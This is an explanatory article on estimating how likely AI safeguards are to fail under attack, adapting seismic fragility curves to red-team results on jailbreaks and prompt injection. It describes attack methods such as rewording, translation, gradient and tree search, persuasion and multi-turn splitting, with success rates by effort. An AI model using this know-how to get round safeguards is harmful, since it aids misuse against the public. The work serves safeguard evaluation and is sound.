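# Estimating how likely an AI safeguard is to fail under attack from limited red-team data

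## What is being estimated

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to refuse such requests and add filters that block suspicious inputs and outputs. Attackers often find ways around these measures. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

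Most safeguards fail some of the time, and the probability of failure rises with the attacker's effort. Developers and outside testers estimate this probability by red-teaming, which means attacking the safeguard themselves to see when it fails. They can run only a limited number of tests, and a real attacker may try for longer or use other methods.

### Safeguards and red-team tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three kinds of protection against misuse. System safeguards prevent people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep dangerous users off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection effective as new attacks appear. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses all three kinds: refusal training,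 classifiers that check each input and output, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reporting weaknesses, and daily retraining against the weaknesses found.

A red-team test of such a system has four parts: a request, an attack, a response and a judge. The request states what the attacker wants, such as instructions for a phishing website. The attack changes the request into a form that the safeguard may let through, perhaps by rewording it, translating it or wrapping it in a story. The system then responds with an answer, a refusal or a blocked message. The judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides whether the response counts as a failure of the safeguard. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines the attack as a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt P into T(P),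 and has the judge compare the response with P, not with T(P). The attack may disguise the request so well that nobody could tell from T(P) alone whether the response gave the attacker what he wanted.

Testers disagree about what the judge should count. The crudest rule counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. A stricter method, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of 0 and any other response a score of (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. Scores therefore run from 0 to 1, and a response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, which falls just short of a threshold of "above 0.5". Other testers compare responses with those of the unprotected model. In the human red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which concerns a system of input and output classifiers, participants looked for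 one strategy that would work on eight harmful queries, and a response succeeded if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues set no threshold at this stage and grade each response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).

### Attack success rates

Testers usually sum up a batch of tests as an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write ASR@1 for the rate when the attacker tries each request once, and ASR@N when the attacker may try each request N times and needs only one success:

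ASR@N = expected value of (requests with at least one success in N attempts ÷ all requests)

The words "expected value" distinguish the quantity of interest from the percentage measured in a particular test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and it is routine in medical statistics. The survival rate among patients in a trial estimates the rate in a wider population, and the trial is of little use until somebody specifies that population. An ASR likewise estimates a probability, which published studies often leave undefined.

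Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, take up the same question and begin with what the percentage is a percentage of. An ASR of the usual kind is a share of requests, not of responses. If the attacker succeeds on any one of the K responses to a request, the whole request counts as a success, however many refusals came before. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

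P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose that a tester sends a model 100 requests 90 times each, and that every response has the same 1% chance of being harmful. About 90 of the 9,000 responses will be harmful, so the share of harmful responses is 1%. With p = 0.01 and K = 90, the chance that a request gets at least one harmful response is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. About 60 of the 100 requests will therefore get one, so ASR@90 is about 60%. One can't calculate ASR@90 from the share of harmful responses without further assumptions. If all 90 harmful responses had come from a single request, the share would still be 1%, but ASR@90 would be 1% instead of 60%.

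Real requests differ in difficulty, and attackers learn from their failures, so the formula is an illustration, not a forecast. Experiments do show the effect. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without rewording them, to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. With one response per request, their StrongREJECT-style judge marked none as successful. With 100 responses per request, it marked at least one as successful for half of the requests. In an informal manual review, the figure was about 42%.

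Companies publish both kinds of percentage. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested a browser extension against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but the company computed the ASR as a percentage of attacks, so the result is not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

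### Five conditions behind a failure probability

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers write down a "probabilistic threat model" before measuring anything. Its three components are a criterion of success, a distribution of requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Splitting those conditions into who the attacker is and what resources the attacker may use, and adding the exact system under attack, gives five things to specify. "The probability that the safeguard fails" has no definite value until testers specify all five.

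**The set of requests.** Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Models in that comparison had answered 31% to 52% of the requests with no attack. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy if answered; seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence of danger. Even with a well-chosen list, the success rate is specific to that list, and Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change when the distribution of requests does.

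**The attacker.** The AI Security Institute advises developers to specify who a safeguard is supposed to stop. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, consider someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The attacker's access also matters. Xu and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's internals. But even "black-box attacker using method X" doesn't describe an attacker precisely enough. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one well-known automated method in nine configurations against the open model Mistral-7B, using 100 requests. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average configuration on 39.7%, while at least one configuration succeeded on 88%. The success rate could therefore be about 40%, 69% or 88%,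 depending on whether the attacker picks a configuration at random, knows the best one or tries them all. An attacker who tries them all also makes more attempts, so the difference reflects effort as much as skill.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how much effort the attacker is allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one method and 31% for an older one. The newer method sampled 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method submitted a single response after a long search for the wording of its prompt. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The ranking of methods can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack based on small random edits did worse than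 a competing method at one attempt but better at fifteen.

**The judge.** Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and applied three judges. Attacks that translate the request into a less widely spoken language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 94 according to a trained classifier, and 4 (2.7%) according to a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For a different attack, the StrongREJECT-style judge found 56 successes and the classifier found none, so neither is consistently stricter than the other. Such disagreements can come from different definitions of failure or from mistakes, and the study had no independent labels to tell these apart. It also did not repeat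 its complete runs, so its exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the gaps between them.

**The version of the system.** The model is only one part of the system an attacker faces. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The setting in which the model works can matter even more. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced no successes in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A newer version may not be safer in every domain. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the jailbreaks for biological misuse that its experts had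 found in Grok 4.3 were gone from Grok 4.5, but that Grok 4.5 had as many jailbreaks or more in every other domain tested.

Testers often cannot attack the final product because the developer is still changing it. Clymer and colleagues allow them to test a substitute, provided its safeguards are no stronger than those in the version released to the public.

### From a single rate to a failure curve

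Four of the five conditions describe the situation of interest. The fifth is effort, and it makes sense to let it vary because nobody knows in advance how long an attacker will persist. A failure curve does this by plotting the probability that the safeguard has failed against the effort the attacker has spent so far. The curve starts low and climbs, because extra effort can produce more successes but cannot undo earlier ones.

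A few published results give points on such a curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For the later Claude Opus 5, figures reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) put the attacker's chance of success at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Opus 5 looks far more robust on these numbers, but its risk still grew tenfold over fifteen attempts, which the single-attempt figure alone would not show.

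Many evaluations give a verdict instead. The *AI Security Leaderboard* calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain of misuse, and it lists how many such jailbreaks its testers found and how much they cost to find. A clear threshold makes systems easy to compare, but it excludes a technique that works on 74% of requests and treats one that works on 76% the same as one that always works. Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, the entry is a lower bound on the cost, since an attacker following the same approach would probably have to spend at least as much as they did, and possibly far more.

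A worst-case guarantee, which states that no input of a given kind can make the safeguard fail, is a much stronger claim than either. One successful attack refutes it, so red-teaming works well as a search for counterexamples and needs no statistics. No number of unsuccessful attacks can establish it, because the next input might work. A failure curve describes a specified attacker using specified methods. It can stay close to zero at every level of effort tested even if a method the testers never thought of defeats the safeguard immediately.

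AI safety researchers have already proposed plotting failure against effort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve of successes against the number of repeated requests, and Clymer and colleagues would draw one for each member of a red team, showing harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent. Earthquake and nuclear engineers use a more developed version, the fragility curve, which gives the probability that a structure fails under shaking of a given strength. Nobody appears to have published work applying their full method to an AI safeguard, so parts of it carry over only by analogy.

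Turning red-team results into a usable curve takes three steps. The first is to choose the horizontal axis, since attempts, computing time, money and expert hours do not increase at the same rate. The second is to fit a curve to a small number of tests, many of which end before the safeguard has failed. The third is to say how far to trust the result, given chance variation, judging errors and attackers unlike those in the test. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages, but neither figure is the probability of a breach in actual use.

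## Measuring how hard an attacker tries

The horizontal axis of a failure curve shows the attacker's effort, which testers can measure in several ways. They can measure the number of attempts, the computation used, the money spent or the hours an expert works, or they can compare the attacker's capability with the target's. Engineers call the quantity on this axis the intensity measure. If testers choose a poor one, attackers with very different chances of success will get the same score, and the curve will be wrong for most of them.

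### Two tests from earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have the same problem. Earthquakes differ in magnitude, distance, duration and the mix of fast and slow vibrations, all of which affect the damage to a building. Engineers can estimate the probability of failure for every combination of magnitude and distance, which produces a surface instead of a curve, as in *Seismic reliability assessment of classical columns subjected to near-fault ground motions* (2013). They also commonly reduce the shaking to one number, such as peak ground acceleration, and plot the probability of failure against it as a curve.

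Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, compared such numbers by their efficiency and sufficiency. An efficient measure predicts the structure's response with little scatter. For a failure curve, this means that the structure's capacity, the intensity at which it fails, should vary little from one earthquake to the next. The usual statistic for this scatter is the dispersion, the standard deviation of the logarithm of capacity. If n tests each reveal one capacity, the standard error of the average log capacity is the dispersion divided by √n, so a measure with half the dispersion needs only a quarter as many tests for the same precision.

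A sufficient measure makes other information unnecessary. If e is the intensity and x is any other feature of the earthquake, sufficiency requires

P(failure | e, x) = P(failure | e)

*Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves* (2023) gives a condition for reducing seismic risk to a single number. Earthquakes with the same value must be equally likely to cause damage, whatever their other characteristics, chiefly magnitude and distance. Peak acceleration is not sufficient if distant earthquakes do more damage than nearby ones with the same peak acceleration.

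A better measure often accounts for the structure. Spectral acceleration is the peak response of a simple oscillator that sways at the building's own frequency. For a steel frame, *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (2014) found a smaller dispersion with spectral acceleration than with peak ground acceleration.

A tester could apply both tests to an AI safeguard by continuing each attack until it succeeds, recording the effort, and checking whether the attack method or the attacker's skill still predicts failure among cases with equal effort. Nobody seems to have published such an exercise in full, but several studies report relevant results.

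Engineers also consider practicality and "hazard computability", meaning whether they can estimate how often shaking of a given strength will occur (Khosravikia and Clayton, 2020). The equivalent for AI is whether developers can estimate how much effort real attackers will make. Rudman et al. (2024), in *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model*, judged measures by the accuracy of the resulting risk estimates, using direct simulation as the benchmark. AI developers have no comparable benchmark because nobody can simulate the full range of real attackers.

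### Attempts and steps

The number of attempts is the easiest measure of effort to record. A tester counts the prompts sent to the system, and a developer can count real users' prompts from its logs. This count leaves out the work that goes into each prompt. Automated attacks usually work in steps, and *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) points out that each method defines a step differently. A step may be a random edit to the request, a round of rewriting by a second language model, a new generation of prompts derived from earlier ones, or an update that uses the target model's internals.

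These steps differ greatly in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation for the computation a language model needs to process text:

computation ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) uses about 3.5 trillion floating-point operations (3.5 TFLOPs) to write a response of 250 tokens, or word fragments. When an attack puts the request into a ready-made template, each step takes little more compute than that. A gradient attack uses the model's internals to search for an effective string of characters, testing 128 candidates per step. At about 100 tokens per candidate, one step takes nearly 190 TFLOPs, more than 50 times the compute of a template step, not counting the judge.

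*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) illustrates the trouble with step counts. Franco ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later on Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the response as harmful. The strongest attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and develops them further for up to three steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that attacks that succeed usually do so within one or two steps, and that more steps help the attacker little.

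The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Against Fable 5, the first step succeeded on 3.2% of requests, and the next two steps together succeeded on 3.0% of those that remained. The average success rate per step fell by about half after the first step, and nearly half of all successes needed a second or third step. This split is approximate, since the main results give slightly different totals (393 successes against Fable 5 and 685 against Fable 5.1). The search stopped at three steps, so it didn't measure what a tenth or hundredth step would achieve.

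A single step of the tree search can also contain many prompts. Franco let the search keep four branches and write three new versions of each, so a model that failed "in one step" may have faced a dozen prompts. A persuasion attack, which rewords the request once and uses no feedback, also counts as one step. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded on 7.63% of requests, compared with about 4.7% for the first step of the tree search. Against Fable 5, persuasion did worse than the first step of the search, at 0.42% compared with about 3.2%. Step count therefore fails the sufficiency test, because success rates still differ greatly between kinds of attack when the number of steps is the same.

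The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort when comparing attack methods. Franco used fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, in 46,956 attempts against each of the two older models. These attempts succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. The persuasion attack succeeded 235 and 33 times, respectively, with a sixth as many attempts.

Testers must also decide whether an attempt counts if the system returns nothing. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. The tree search succeeded on 8.5% of all requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Among requests that drew a response, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. The rate over all requests matters to an attacker who pays for every attempt, while the rate among answered requests is more useful to someone studying how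 the models behave once they respond.

Counting attempts measures effort best when the tester repeats one method against one system, because each attempt then takes similar work. Counting also suits safeguards that limit attempts, such as an account ban after a fixed number of blocked prompts.

### Computation

Computation puts different methods on a common scale. The tester adds up the floating-point operations (FLOPs) for the target's responses, any gradient calculations and any second model that writes the prompts. Wang and colleagues did this for four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. GPT-5 served as the judge and scored each response from 1 to 10. To the average score S they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

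S(B) = a + b(1 − e^(−cB))

Here B is the computation in TFLOPs, a is the starting score, a + b is the ceiling, and c determines how fast the score approaches the ceiling. Half of the possible improvement occurs by B = (ln 2)/c. A separate score, from 0 to 10, measured how closely the response matched the harmful content requested.

| Attack | Starting score | Ceiling | TFLOPs to half the improvement | Ceiling for relevance |
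|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | 9.11 | 9.80 | 1,391 | 3.86 |
| Evolutionary search | 7.17 | 8.92 | 2,848 | 3.00 |
| Random edits | 3.79 | 8.83 | 1,322 | 5.38 |
| Gradient search | 3.19 | 5.16 | 3,221 | 1.46 |

Each curve fits its attack well, with R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) between 0.91 and 0.997. The paper calls S an attack success rate, but it is an average score, not a probability. An average of 5 could mean that every response was moderately harmful, or that some were very harmful and the rest were refusals. The computation needed for half the improvement is therefore not a median capacity, which is the intensity at which half of the cases have failed. To get a failure curve from these data, one would have to choose a threshold score and count the requests that reached it.

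Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on ten open models, with up to ten queries per request, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Their main set of requests was 200 entries from HarmBench, a public list. Their risk-compute curve shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded at each level of average computation per request. They summarize the curve mainly by the computation at which that share first reaches 50%.

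For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, that figure was 22.8 TFLOPs for templates, 38.9 for rewriting and 399.7 for the gradient attack. After ten queries the success rates were 94%, 97% and 73%. The attacks look broadly similar when measured in queries, but the gradient attack needs over 17 times as much computation as templates. This difference matters to an attacker who wants a method that needs little computation. It is also a bad sign for anyone who hopes to predict failure from one curve, because the same amount of computation gives very different chances of success depending on the method.

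Other results from the study are also evidence against sufficiency. Moving from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion one multiplied the computation needed for the gradient attack by 20, but for the template attack by only 2.8. For a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, the computation needed to reach 50% with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the two ends. A curve that pools the categories will be wrong for an attacker interested in only one of them.

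The horizontal axis of these curves also needs care, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stop each attack when it succeeds and average the computation over all requests. If the attack succeeds on the first query for half the requests and fails on all ten queries for the other half, the average is 5.5 queries, but an attacker with a resistant request has already made ten. A tester who wants a failure curve should record the computation used on each request separately. The paper's formula for computation also includes the judge, but an 8-billion-parameter judge reading 2,000 tokens would need about 32 TFLOPs. That is more than several of the reported totals, so those totals can't include all of the judge's computation.

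FLOPs don't account for delays, limits on how fast a user may send requests, or the chance that the developer notices the attack, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating them also requires the model's parameter count, which companies usually keep secret for their commercial models. Outside testers can estimate the parameter count, but any error carries over to the FLOP values on the horizontal axis.

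### Money and expert hours

Money can combine human and machine effort in a single measure. The tester adds up fees for using the model, rented computers, wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts. This is practical for commercial models because the tester can total the fees without knowing the model's size. Franco ran out of credit and dropped a rewriting attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. Money also fits the way developers describe attackers. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical attacker has less than $30,000, a limit the tester can mark on a graph with dollars on the horizontal axis.

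Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the factor for converting FLOPs into dollars depends on the hardware or contract. Their computing times suggest that it also depends on the attack. A full run of the gradient attack took about 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.5 to 1 hour for either of the other attacks. The gradient attack therefore took between 3 and 20 times as long, although the FLOP formula puts a gradient step at more than 50 times a template step. Part of the difference may come from the judge, which runs in every attack. A tester who needs a cost in dollars should record what each attack actually costs.

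A curve that measures effort in dollars will go out of date as computing gets cheaper, and an attacker with stolen accounts or free access to a university's computers can do more with the same budget. A thousand dollars might also buy either a few hours of an expert's time or a very large number of automated prompts, and nothing suggests that the two produce the same probability of failure. Money probably fails the sufficiency test for this reason, but there are too few published figures to show by how much. Most of them, including those in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, are amounts that testers spent to find one jailbreak.

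Expert hours are a suitable measure of effort for attacks that depend on human ingenuity. Testers can record each person's working time, including preparation, and note when each success occurs. The UK AI Security Institute has reported the hours its experts needed to find a first jailbreak. Testers should also report how many people worked at once, because ten people working for an hour may try ten different ideas but have less chance to build on what worked than one person working for ten hours.

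An hour of work is hard to interpret without knowing who did it. Someone who broke last year's version of a safeguard may break the new one in minutes, while a newcomer may take weeks. An expert with an automated attacker can also make thousands of attempts in an hour. These differences in experience and tools add scatter, so hours are likely to be inefficient in a mixed group of testers. Recording each tester's experience and tools, and fitting a separate curve for each group of similar testers, makes hours more useful. A direct test of sufficiency would give people with different experience the same target and compare their success at equal hours.

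### Capability relative to the target

Attempts, computation, money and hours all measure what an attacker uses, whereas an attacker's capability stays the same however long the attack lasts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers and compared each one's capability with its target's, as measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The study covered more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 target models and 50 requests from HarmBench. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts per request and used up to four methods, and the researchers kept the most successful method for each pair.

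They define the capability gap with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches a score between 0 and 1 over the whole number line:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + m

This makes the success rate an S-shaped curve when plotted against the gap. Across the targets, excluding the four that fitted badly, the median line had k = 1.73 and m = −0.79. On that line, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The success rate reaches 50% when the gap is 0.46 and falls to about 7% when the gap is −1.

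Like spectral acceleration, the capability gap depends on the target as well as the attack. It also has some predictive power. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched results for commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that the researchers left out of the fit.

The capability gap does not pass the sufficiency test, though. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. The method of attack also shifted the curve, and tree search did best at large gaps. Exam scores in the social sciences predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering, so the overall score leaves out something about persuasion. This design also fixes the number of attempts, but a weak attacker with 10,000 attempts may well do better than a strong one with 25. The capability gap works better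 as a second variable alongside attempts or cost, which would give a surface like the one engineers draw over magnitude and distance.

The study also comes closest to a capability curve for human attackers, but the human part is an extrapolation. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, while their strongest AI attacker scored only about 0.62. On the median line, this person would succeed on 31% of requests against a model with the same score and on about 11% against a model with a score of 0.95. The researchers note that people learn during an attack and apply what they discover to later requests, which the study's four automated methods do not fully imitate. An expert who finds a new weakness can therefore become far more dangerous with the same MMLU-Pro score.

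### A separate curve for each family of attacks

No single scale orders all attacks, because a better method can outperform a weaker one no matter how much effort goes into the weaker one. In the fitted curves of Wang and colleagues, the rewriting attack starts at a score of 9.11, while random edits level off at 8.83, so random edits would never catch up, however much computation the attacker used. The ranking also depends on what counts as success. On the relevance score, random edits overtake rewriting at about 1,000 TFLOPs.

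Reusing an attack also takes less effort than discovering it. Panfilov and colleagues observe that some strategies discovered by people, such as spreading a request over several turns of conversation, do not emerge naturally from automated methods but work on many models once somebody has found them. Finding such a strategy may take weeks, but a later attacker only needs to copy it. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar effect when they developed gradient attacks on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly to about 15% and then levelled off, so more effort did not improve it. Testers should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it.

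Pooling such different attacks can produce a badly wrong curve. Suppose half of all attackers know a trick that works on the first attempt and the other half need 1,000 attempts. The true probability of failure is 50% at one attempt and stays there until the thousandth. A tester who assumes that log capacity follows a single bell curve with the true mean and spread will estimate only 16% at one attempt. That curve reaches 50% at about 32 attempts, although no safeguard actually fails at that point.

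A separate curve for each family of attacks avoids this mistake. The steps within a family take similar effort, which should reduce the dispersion, and the tester can choose a suitable measure for each family, such as attempts for random edits and hours for human experts. Separate curves also show changes that an average would hide. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version and found that the training cut the success rate of the rewriting attack after ten queries from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Even for the rewriting attack, the two curves crossed, and the original model was more robust at low levels of computation.

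Separate curves need more data. If a tester divides 400 tests equally among four families, each curve rests on 100 tests, and its standard error doubles unless the dispersion falls as well. The tester must also combine the curves again to estimate the overall risk. If every attacker uses one family and the families share a common scale of effort, the overall probability is

P(failure | e) = w₁F₁(e) + w₂F₂(e) + …

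where F₁ is the failure curve for the first family and w₁ is the share of attackers who use it. A red-team test can estimate the curves but not the shares, which depend on who the attackers are and what they know. Real attackers also switch methods when one fails, so the overall probability can be higher than any single curve suggests, just as Maple and colleagues' nine configurations together beat the best one alone.

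Grouping attacks into families is partly a matter of judgement. Broad families bring back the scatter the tester wanted to remove, while narrow ones leave too few tests for each curve. The tester also cannot draw a curve for a family of attacks that nobody has discovered.

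## The failure curve and its two kinds of uncertainty

A tester who has chosen one family of attacks and one measure of effort can write the failure curve as a formula. The formula starts from the safeguard's capacity, which is the effort needed to make it fail in a given case. Capacity varies widely, so one harmful request may succeed after $2 of attempts and another only after $2,000. The probability of failure at a given effort is the share of cases whose capacity is at or below that effort, so the distribution of capacities determines the curve.

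### The lognormal curve

Engineers usually assume that capacity has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Two numbers then fix the whole curve: the median capacity A and the dispersion b. The probability of failure at effort a depends on how far ln a lies from ln A, measured in units of b:

P(failure | a) = P(capacity ≤ a) = Φ(ln(a/A)/b)

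Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most z.

Suppose A is $100 and b is 1.0. At $100 the logarithm is zero, and Φ(0) is 50%. At $20 the logarithm is ln(0.2), or −1.61, and Φ(−1.61) is about 5%. At $500 it is +1.61, which gives about 95%. Roughly two-thirds of cases fail between $37 and $272.

A smaller dispersion makes the curve steeper. With b = 0.1, about 95% of cases would fail between $82 and $122. If b shrinks to zero, the curve becomes a step, where no cases fail below the median and all cases fail above it. A report from ERDC, the US Army's engineering research centre, associates the step with systems that are brittle or very well understood, and the gradual S-shape with systems that are elastic or poorly understood.

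### Arguments for and against the lognormal form

The method comes from safety studies of nuclear power plants. *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant* (Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues, 1980) set out a way to find the chance that an earthquake would melt the core of the Oyster Creek plant. Analysts first estimate how often shaking of each strength will occur. They then use the lognormal curve to estimate how likely each structure and piece of equipment is to fail at that strength. Finally, they combine the two estimates.

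One argument for using a lognormal distribution is that capacity is often a product of several factors. *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Salmon and Whittaker, 2015) describes how engineers multiply separate safety factors for properties such as strength, damping and the energy a structure absorbs as it deforms. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution.

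Analysts also use the lognormal form because it is convenient. Like capacity, a lognormal variable can't be negative. A curve with two parameters needs little data and is easy to combine with the rest of a risk assessment. *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* attributes the nearly unanimous use of the lognormal form to such convenience and calls the form's validity questionable. The form is still used, for example in *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves via sequential design* (2025).

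Engineers can check the lognormal assumption when they have enough data. Mai, Konakli and Sudret (2017), in *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, simulated a three-storey steel frame under many artificial earthquakes. They estimated the failure curve without assuming a shape, for instance by grouping earthquakes of similar strength and counting the failures in each group, and compared the result with lognormal curves. The accuracy of the lognormal curves depended on the intensity measure, the definition of failure and, most of all, the method used to estimate the two parameters.

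The argument from multiplication is somewhat persuasive for an AI safeguard. Suppose that an attempt must get past an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter, and that it passes them independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The expected number of attempts is then 1/(p₁p₂p₃), which is a product of three factors. But three is a small number of factors, and the layers may not be independent, since a single trick may defeat all three at once.

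The lognormal curve also starts at 0% for zero effort and approaches 100% as effort grows. Neither has to be true of a safeguard. Models answer some supposedly harmful requests without any attack, and the gradient attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred between models stopped improving well short of 100%. A tester can add a floor and a ceiling to the curve, but then has two more numbers to estimate.

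Gray Swan's success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which allows a rough check of whether the failure curve is lognormal. On a lognormal curve, every tenfold increase in effort raises ln(a/A)/b by the same amount. Here the first tenfold increase implies a dispersion b of about 1.8, and the second implies about 3. A lognormal curve through the first two points would give about 80% at a hundred attempts, well above the measured 63%. Three percentages without margins of error are too little evidence to determine the curve's shape, but they are a reason to plot the data before assuming one.

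The choice of shape matters most at low levels of effort, where tests produce few failures. Suppose that log capacity follows a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve with heavier tails, with the same median of $100 and the same standard deviation of 1.0. At $20, the lognormal gives 5.4% and the logistic 5.1%. At $5 they give 0.14% and 0.43%, and at $1 about 0.0002% and 0.02%, a difference of more than a hundredfold. No test of ordinary size could tell the curves apart around $20, but they would lead a developer worried about thousands of attackers spending $1 each to very different conclusions.

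A structure or safeguard that can fail in more than one way fails at the lowest of its capacities, and the lower of two lognormal capacities is not exactly lognormal. Salmon and Whittaker simulated 10,000 capacities for each of two ways in which a component might fail. The lognormal form still fitted well in their example, although they warn that it may not in others. Ignoring one of the two ways of failing caused a larger error. When the medians were within 5% of each other and the capacities were only weakly correlated, a calculation based on the weaker one alone gave just 76% of the true failure frequency. A tester who reports only the most successful attack on a safeguard makes the same mistake if a different attack that takes similar effort works on different requests.

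### Splitting the dispersion in two

Up to this point b has stood for all the scatter in capacity. Kennedy and colleagues divided it in two by writing capacity as a product:

capacity = A × R × U

Here A is the best estimate of the median capacity. R and U are lognormal variables with a median of 1 and dispersions of bR and bU, respectively. R varies from one case to the next and represents aleatory variability, which the model treats as chance. U is a correction to the estimated median. It has the same value in every case, but nobody knows that value, so bU represents epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge.

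For the power plant, bR covered variation in the materials and differences between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration. bU covered incomplete knowledge of the materials and errors from approximate calculations. Kennedy and colleagues argued that analysts should keep the two separate because a single probability of failure doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is.

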